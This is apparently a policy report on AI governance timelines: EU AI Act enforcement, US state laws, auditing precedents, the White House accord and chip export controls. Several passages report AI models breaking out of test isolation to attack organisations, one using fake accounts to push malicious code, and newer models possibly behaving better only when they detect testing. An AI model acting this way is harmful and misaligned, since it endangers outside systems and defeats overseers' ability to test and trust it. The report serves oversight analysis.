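Under President Trump, the US and China began again with a narrower aim. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that they would hold a dialogue. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington,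 in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid.

The visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced two commitments on AI, both listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The first is a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with a round in November. The second is a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

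The incident channel could be useful. If a model from an American company broke into computers in China, for example, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the American government. But in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two presidents agreed to no limits on what either country may build and no verification. The channel also relies on the country with the problem to report it.

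### Can smaller countries start without them?

The pessimistic view is that rivalry has ruled out a treaty. The two countries that matter most have stayed out of both the September and the November declarations, and have agreed with each other only to talk. Balakrishnan told an audience in New York that China missed the industrial revolution, blames that for a century of humiliation, and does not intend to miss this one. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). The Bridgetown summit was meant to help the same kind of countries, so the world could end up with two sets of institutions and no common rules for the leading developers.

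An agreement may still be possible. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they accepted the test ban and, later, each other's missile inspectors. But they did so when both governments wanted a deal, and a takeoff may not leave time to wait until rival governments want one.

On a more hopeful view, a coalition can build an institution that larger powers join later. The IAEA is a partial precedent. The Soviet Union joined the drafting only after the United States and its friends had started without it, but their coalition already included a superpower and offered nuclear material and technology that other countries wanted. The landmine treaty had no such advantage, and the largest military powers are still outside it after almost three decades.

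A coalition on AI would therefore need something to offer or withhold. In his message to Bridgetown, Macron proposed that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. The coalition has some leverage because its members include several rich markets and the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Two of the leading American developers have signed the Paris text even though their government hasn't.

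Conditions on market access would work best on products that companies sell. A company could accept the conditions for its public models and still use a stronger one internally, unless the coalition made access depend on how the company handled both. The conditions would have almost no effect on a military project. The US government might also respond to restrictions on American companies with tariffs, which small countries could not withstand for long.

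Preparing for a treaty seems a better use of a coalition than trying to restrain the United States and China directly. Its members can agree on tests and incident categories, train evaluators and draft treaty articles without American or Chinese consent. Britain and Norway took a small step of this kind on 12 November with the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security and international governance. The chemical weapons inspectorate needed four years of such work before its first inspections, even though every government involved had already agreed on the text. If the United States and China decided in 2029 to limit AI, they would get inspectors much sooner if other countries had spent the previous two years training them.

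## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

A government can regulate the companies that sell AI in its own market without waiting for a treaty. The European Union has done this with the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member countries without ratification. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of the most capable models in August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses of AI, the core of the original proposal, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, largely because the supporting technical standards are late.

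### From proposal to staged duties

The Commission first made the case for binding rules in a white paper in February 2020, which is a reasonable date for when it raised the alarm. Its 2021 proposal treated AI much like other products that have safety rules. It would have banned a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies selling AI for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, would have had to manage the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Chatbots would have had to disclose that they were AI, and most other software would have faced no new duties.

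National governments agreed on their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament voted on its own position in June 2023. The two reached a political deal in the last round of talks, on 6–8 December 2023, according to André's *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*. The act came into force on 1 August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal.

Most duties began later, to give companies and regulators time to prepare. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) sets out the schedule, including the EU's 2026 changes.

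| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or of children |
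| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

### The digital omnibus

The two postponements come from the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The final text on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards weren't ready, and many countries had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules.

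The European Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other guidance. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them, or the EU will have to pass another delay.

Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and national governments gave final approval on 29 June, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules would otherwise have started six days later. The whole process took eight months, which is very quick for EU legislation.

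The omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in using AI, moved most of the rules for machinery into a separate law, and clarified an exemption for older products. A company that sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products early, although software that changes often would soon lose the exemption.

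### Why the standards are late

The act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, a high-risk system must be suitably accurate, and people must be able to oversee it. A harmonised standard turns such a requirement into steps that a company can follow and an assessor can check. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* divides the process into six steps:

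1. The Commission makes a formal request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies collect comments, and the committee may revise the draft.
4. The members of CEN and CENELEC vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

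Consultants check the draft against the Commission's request before the vote, because only small changes are possible afterwards. The presumption of compliance begins only when the Commission cites the standard.

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

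EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be finished. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out for comment in October 2025. The vote closed in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July. Digital Policy Alert records that the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026. That was three years and five months after the request, and drafting took nearly two and a half of those years. The other standards were still in development in October 2026.

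In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the standards work closely, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. Some experts wanted to meet the August 2026 deadline, while others worried about technical quality. Smith also blames the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and a schedule that was tight from the start.

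The Commission asked for small companies and civil society groups to have a say, which takes time, as its own research service, the Joint Research Centre, acknowledges. The committee also started before the law was final. Standards committees usually write down methods that engineers already agree on, and for many of these questions there probably were no agreed methods.

In a five-to-ten-year takeoff, a committee writing a test for one kind of AI may finish after companies have moved on to another. A quality-management standard stays relevant for longer because it covers how a company assigns responsibility, documents its work and deals with faults. However, it gives a regulator less information than a test would about whether a particular model is dangerous.

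### ChatGPT and the 10²⁵ threshold

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use, which was a problem for models without one. The same language model can write poems, screen job applicants or help someone break into a computer. National governments had started to discuss such models before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the position they adopted six days later already mentioned them. But ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and Parliament added much more detailed rules to its version in 2023.

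The final act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

The act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers). A common rough estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the values that a model learns) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on the same data would take it just over. Developers do this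 calculation themselves, and the technical means for outsiders to check it are still immature.

The most advanced models had passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations before negotiators agreed on it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By mid-2025, less than two years after the political deal, Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the threshold. It estimated that the largest, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about fifty times the threshold.

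The rules still cover the leading models, which are all far above the threshold. But the upper tier now also includes many models well behind the leaders, and better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power. The Commission can deal with smaller models by designating them one at a time. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. On paper, this is much faster than changing the ozone limits, which takes about fourteen months.

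### A code of practice in under a year

The duties for general-purpose models were due in August 2025, before harmonised standards could be ready, so the act provided for a code of practice. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, appointed thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They began on 30 September 2024, took comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups, and published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The process still took less than a third of the time that the first standard needed to be requested, drafted, voted on and cited.

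The code was quicker mainly because a small group wrote it and national standards bodies didn't vote on it. It was also voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

The code was quicker to produce than harmonised standards, but it carries less legal weight. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the act, but it gives them no presumption of compliance. Those that don't sign have the same duties and must find another way to show that they meet them. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so the code was likely to remain the main guide for years.

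### What the AI Office has started to enforce

Until August 2026 the AI Office could only talk to developers. It can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales. The European Commission still describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's preferred first step.

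The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that national authorities, rather than the office, enforce the act for most AI systems that don't come from the developer of the underlying model. It adds that enforcement will depend on each country giving its authorities enough money and staff.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

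The office then faced a harder case involving two incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission questioned both companies in October. In November it asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

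By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' answers.

The Commission may not have the authority to punish either company, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act applies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the act will have much the same gap for models used internally as the Council of Europe's treaty.

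August 2026 still counts as the start of working oversight for general-purpose models, because the AI Office can examine a model without an invitation and act on what it finds. METR could do neither at Anthropic. But the office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Three campaign groups point out in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

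### California and New York

California moved faster with a narrower law, though its first attempt failed. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

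Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill.

SB 53 drops the audits and the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and follow them. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within one day if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, the stage the EU may struggle to reach. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for such companies. SB 53 also gives the state no general right to inspect a model, so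 its officials depend mainly on company reports and whistleblowers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

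By the end of 2025, no federal law had overridden SB 53 or RAISE. That July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for a federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 or RAISE takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which probably makes a simple override harder to pass.

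| Measure | Alarm | Start of drafting | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | February 2020 | By April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | November 2022 | By December 2022 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Partial, from January 2026 |
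| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 (due) | None yet |

The agreement date for the AI Act is the date of the final vote by national governments. For the two state laws, the alarm date is the date of the first bill on the subject. Measured by these dates, the EU took three years and eight months to establish oversight of general-purpose models and at least seven years and nine months for high-risk uses.

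### Did the EU act too early?

Critics say that the EU wrote detailed rules before it understood the technology. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time. The record partly supports this view. The EU set the date for the high-risk rules before the standards existed, and then had to postpone it. Its original draft also did not cover the kind of AI that soon mattered most.

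But starting early helped the EU when ChatGPT arrived. A bill was already in progress, so lawmakers could add a chapter on general-purpose models and reach a deal within about thirteen months. If the Commission had started in December 2022 and worked at the same pace, the law would have come into force around March 2026 and the AI Office would have gained its powers in 2028. The criticism that the EU acted too early therefore applies much more to the high-risk rules than to the rules for general-purpose models.

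As defenders of the act point out, the EU can use delegated acts and codes of practice to update the training threshold and the methods that developers use to assess risks. But neither could extend the act to research that it exempts, because EU law limits delegated acts to a law's "non-essential elements" and a code can only explain duties that the act already contains. If the courts decide that the summer's incidents fall under that exemption, Parliament and the national governments will have to amend the act. The omnibus took them eight months, and it gave companies a delay that many wanted. A new duty that companies opposed would probably take longer.

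## Independent audits of accounts, nuclear plants and AI companies

The EU took three years and eight months to get an office that can examine a general-purpose AI model. Two older American inspectorates, one for company auditors and one for nuclear power stations, started work within two years of the disasters that prompted them. In September 2026 six AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, and in December they agreed to do so by the end of the year. Companies can hire auditors quickly, but nobody yet has reliable methods for some of the checks those auditors are supposed to make.

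### From Enron to the first inspections

Enron, an energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing much more than the audit fee if it was strict.

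Until then, American accountants had mostly supervised themselves. Every three years the big firms reviewed one another's work. In its review of Andersen, published a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte found Andersen's system of quality control sound.

Representative Michael Oxley introduced a reform bill in February 2002, and the House passed it in April. Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stricter bill, and accountants lobbied hard against it. On 25 June, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 less than three weeks later. President George W. Bush signed the combined Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

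The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from that work. The board's money comes mainly from fees on listed companies, so an accounting firm can't punish a harsh inspection by taking its business elsewhere. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

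The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator that oversees the board, appointed its first members in October 2002. The chairman, William Webster, resigned within three weeks, after news broke that he had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. But in April 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as interim rules, so it could start inspections without first writing its own. It carried out limited inspections of the four largest firms that year and began its regular programme in 2004.

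Checks on internal controls took longer. An internal control is a procedure for preventing or catching mistakes and fraud, such as having one employee approve a payment and another make it. The act required managers to assess their company's controls every year and an outside auditor to give an opinion on them. Auditors had never done this for listed companies in general, so the board had to write a detailed standard, which it finished in March 2004. These requirements first applied to larger companies whose financial years ended on or after 15 November 2004, more than two years after the act. The work cost far more than the regulator had predicted, and the board replaced the standard in 2007. Small companies were given repeated delays until 2010, when Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's opinion.

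Quick inspections didn't make audits reliable. Two decades later, in 2023, the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

### A nuclear inspectorate run by the industry

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

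In its report that October, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The power companies were already planning something like this. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sent out its first evaluation teams in 1980.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of around twenty people, some on loan from other power companies, to evaluate a plant for roughly two weeks. They watch operators at work, read maintenance records and compare what they find with INPO's standards, which are often stricter than the law. The team gives its report privately to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

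INPO can't fine anyone, so it relies on pressure from other executives and an insurer. At an annual meeting in Atlanta, chief executives heard each plant's score in front of their peers. The power companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good ratings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can shut a plant, backs up both forms of pressure.

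Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant showed how much that last power mattered. The company dismissed INPO's criticism for years. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company's directors that their management was an embarrassment to the industry, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure forced out the management only after the regulator had closed the plant.

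Nuclear companies had good reason to be harsh with each other, because another accident anywhere could have led the government to close everyone's plants. Most also had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing another company's engineers how they worked. Neither was true of accounting firms, which is probably part of why their peer reviews were much gentler.

Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though government rules also became stricter after the accident. INPO's inspectors still missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's steel lid, damage that government inspectors had also missed.

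### Why both started so quickly

Most of what both inspectorates needed already existed. The accounting board could hire from a profession with tens of thousands of experienced auditors and use rules those auditors already knew. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff came from the navy's reactor programme. The chemical weapons inspectorate, by contrast, needed four years of preparation.

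Few people had to agree, either. Congress could pass Sarbanes-Oxley without consulting other countries, and the heads of a few dozen power companies could found INPO without legislation. Access was also easier to arrange, because auditors were already reading their clients' books and a power company can invite people from other power companies into its plants.

AI companies have only some of these advantages. They can hire an auditor without a treaty or a new law, but they compete fiercely with each other, and AI auditors have far fewer established methods to use.

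### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: controls within the company, a team to monitor them, independent audits and oversight by the board of directors. The design looks a lot like Sarbanes-Oxley, and Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force in charge, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission.

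The main difference is that companies must obey Sarbanes-Oxley, whereas the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told companies to report incidents and warned them that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

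The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

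So the auditors are due a month before the standards. That need not matter much, since an auditor could spend January learning how the company works. A more serious problem is that the standards are internal, so a company can make them easy to meet. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

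### Who could audit an AI company

Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the accord does omit these rules. Under the current accord, a company could hire the same firm to design its safety controls and then to judge them, much as Enron paid Andersen for both consulting and auditing. The company could also exclude its biggest risks from the audit and still publish a favourable result.

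Two groups have some of the necessary skills. Accounting and cybersecurity firms know how to test whether a company follows its own procedures, and they have plenty of staff. Ernst & Young, one of the four largest accounting firms, was already advising company boards on the accord in early November (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). Research groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute know much more about how models behave, but they are small. Desai thinks an audit needs both kinds of expertise. One new service for AI agents combines an established type of security audit with technical tests that the auditors repeat every quarter.

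The accord also doesn't settle what an auditor gets to see. Anthropic gave the best access so far, in a separate decision. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, but it kept the right to redact and used it heavily in METR's November study.

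According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reasonable worry makes INPO's method hard to copy. A nuclear engineer from Ohio could safely spend two weeks watching a reactor in Pennsylvania, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to let an OpenAI researcher look through its training methods. Outside specialists with no product of their own avoid much of this problem, though they still can't publish everything they find. METR partly solved this by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so that readers knew where the gaps were.

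The signatories have agreed to no sanctions. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the company's own team and board are supposed to deal with it. The administration could shame the company or ask Congress for a law. European and state authorities have some powers under their own laws, and a June executive order separately covers government access to models before release, but none of this makes an audit under the accord binding. By contrast, the accounting board could bar a firm from auditing listed companies, and a bad INPO rating cost a power company money every year.

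| Measure | Alarm | Start of drafting | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of accounting firms | December 2001 | February 2002 | July 2002 | July 2002 | 2003 |
| Audits of internal controls | December 2001 | February 2002 | July 2002 | July 2002 | Early 2005, at larger companies |
| INPO | March 1979 | Mid-1979 | December 1979 | Not legally binding | 1980, by the industry itself |
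| White House accord | July 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Not legally binding | None yet |

The accord's alarm date is the month when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins. INPO's last date is generous, because its inspectors are independent of the plant they visit but not of the industry, and pressure from insurers and ratings built over several years.

### What METR could and could not check

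METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what the new auditors will face. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a long document published in August, argues among other things that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.) The argument rests on eight claims. One is that the models probably can't do much harm without someone noticing. Another is that a severe hidden misalignment, present in everything a model does, is very unlikely. A third is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by the milder kinds.

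Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it offered METR wider access, so they could not independently check the report's facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

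Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the models' training and Anthropic's safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence suggested.

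If the reviewers agreed that a model is safe because it can't do much, their agreement becomes less reassuring as models improve during a takeoff. The next audit then has to rely on the alignment and monitoring evidence that the reviewers found inadequate.

METR had reached a similar verdict in spring on whether Anthropic's models might automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the company's report, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too coarsely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Six months later, METR estimated that such a speedup had happened.

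Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the reviewer sees any records. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. In August, staff gathering records to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

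METR built up this practice in stages. In October 2025 it reviewed unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report, as described in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March 2026. METR received near-employee access at one company a year after the first review. The other signatories have much less time to give a newly hired auditor comparable access.

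### Can auditing start before the measurements are ready?

An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can check it with the company's bank. There is no similar independent source for checking a model's intentions, and tests of its behaviour can mislead, because a model that detects it's being tested may behave better than usual.

The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran into this problem in the autumn. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models had noticed that they were being tested. An auditor would have to settle that question before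 certifying the newer models as safe, and these two organisations could not settle it even though they are among the best informed in the world.

Other parts of an audit don't depend on it. An auditor can establish whether a company keeps complete logs of what its models do, whether test computers are cut off from the internet, who can copy a model's weights, and whether staff reported every incident they knew about. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened because someone had mistakenly connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. A competent cybersecurity firm could have checked for that fault with existing methods.

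The history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports splitting the work this way. The board inspected accounting firms within a year of the act because it could borrow existing standards, while audits of internal controls had to wait for a new standard. AI companies' auditors could likewise begin by checking logs, isolation and incident reports in 2027, and leave judgements about a model's intentions until researchers have better tests. Nobody knows when those tests will be ready, because the research may not succeed.

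One argument against starting with the easy parts is that a clean audit of procedures could be mistaken for a finding that the model is safe, and investors or governments might relax just as the risk was growing. Desai warns about this misreading and wants every report to state its scope and limits. But waiting would also delay useful findings and experience. METR caught a miscounted survey and prompted the discovery of a break-in while its methods were still immature, and its staff learned how to work inside an AI company by doing it.

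## Export controls on AI chips and models

The US Commerce Department can make a company stop selling something that counts as an export, while an auditor hired under the White House accord can't make a company stop anything. The department has used this power since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models in a single day. No treaty or audit took effect as quickly. But some of the chip rules came one to three years after the problem they addressed, and China obtained a large share of its AI computing power by getting around them.

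### How one bureau can bind an industry

An export control forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most of these rules. Congress gave the department this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and exempted it from the usual requirement to publish a draft and take comments before issuing a rule. The bureau often issues an "interim final rule", which can take effect on publication, and takes comments afterwards.

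The US government can act even faster by writing to one company. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, that selling its A100 and H100 chips to China required a licence, effective immediately.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes advanced AI chips, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would miss many of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used certain American software or machinery. All advanced chip factories use such technology, so the United States did not need the Taiwanese government's agreement to control these chips. The rule works only while foreign companies can't replace American technology.

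### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

The first general controls came on 7 October 2022. Earlier controls had mostly named particular buyers, such as Huawei, so an unlisted company could order chips on their behalf. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, called for tighter controls on chipmaking tools in March 2021. It is reasonable to treat that as the date of the warning, which puts it nineteen months before the rule. Some of the rule's restrictions on tools took effect immediately, and those on chips took effect two weeks later.

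A chip needed a licence if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The bureau dropped the link-speed test in a revision on 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later. The revision also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. By then Chinese companies had been able to buy the redesigned chips for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, a similar redesign of the H100.

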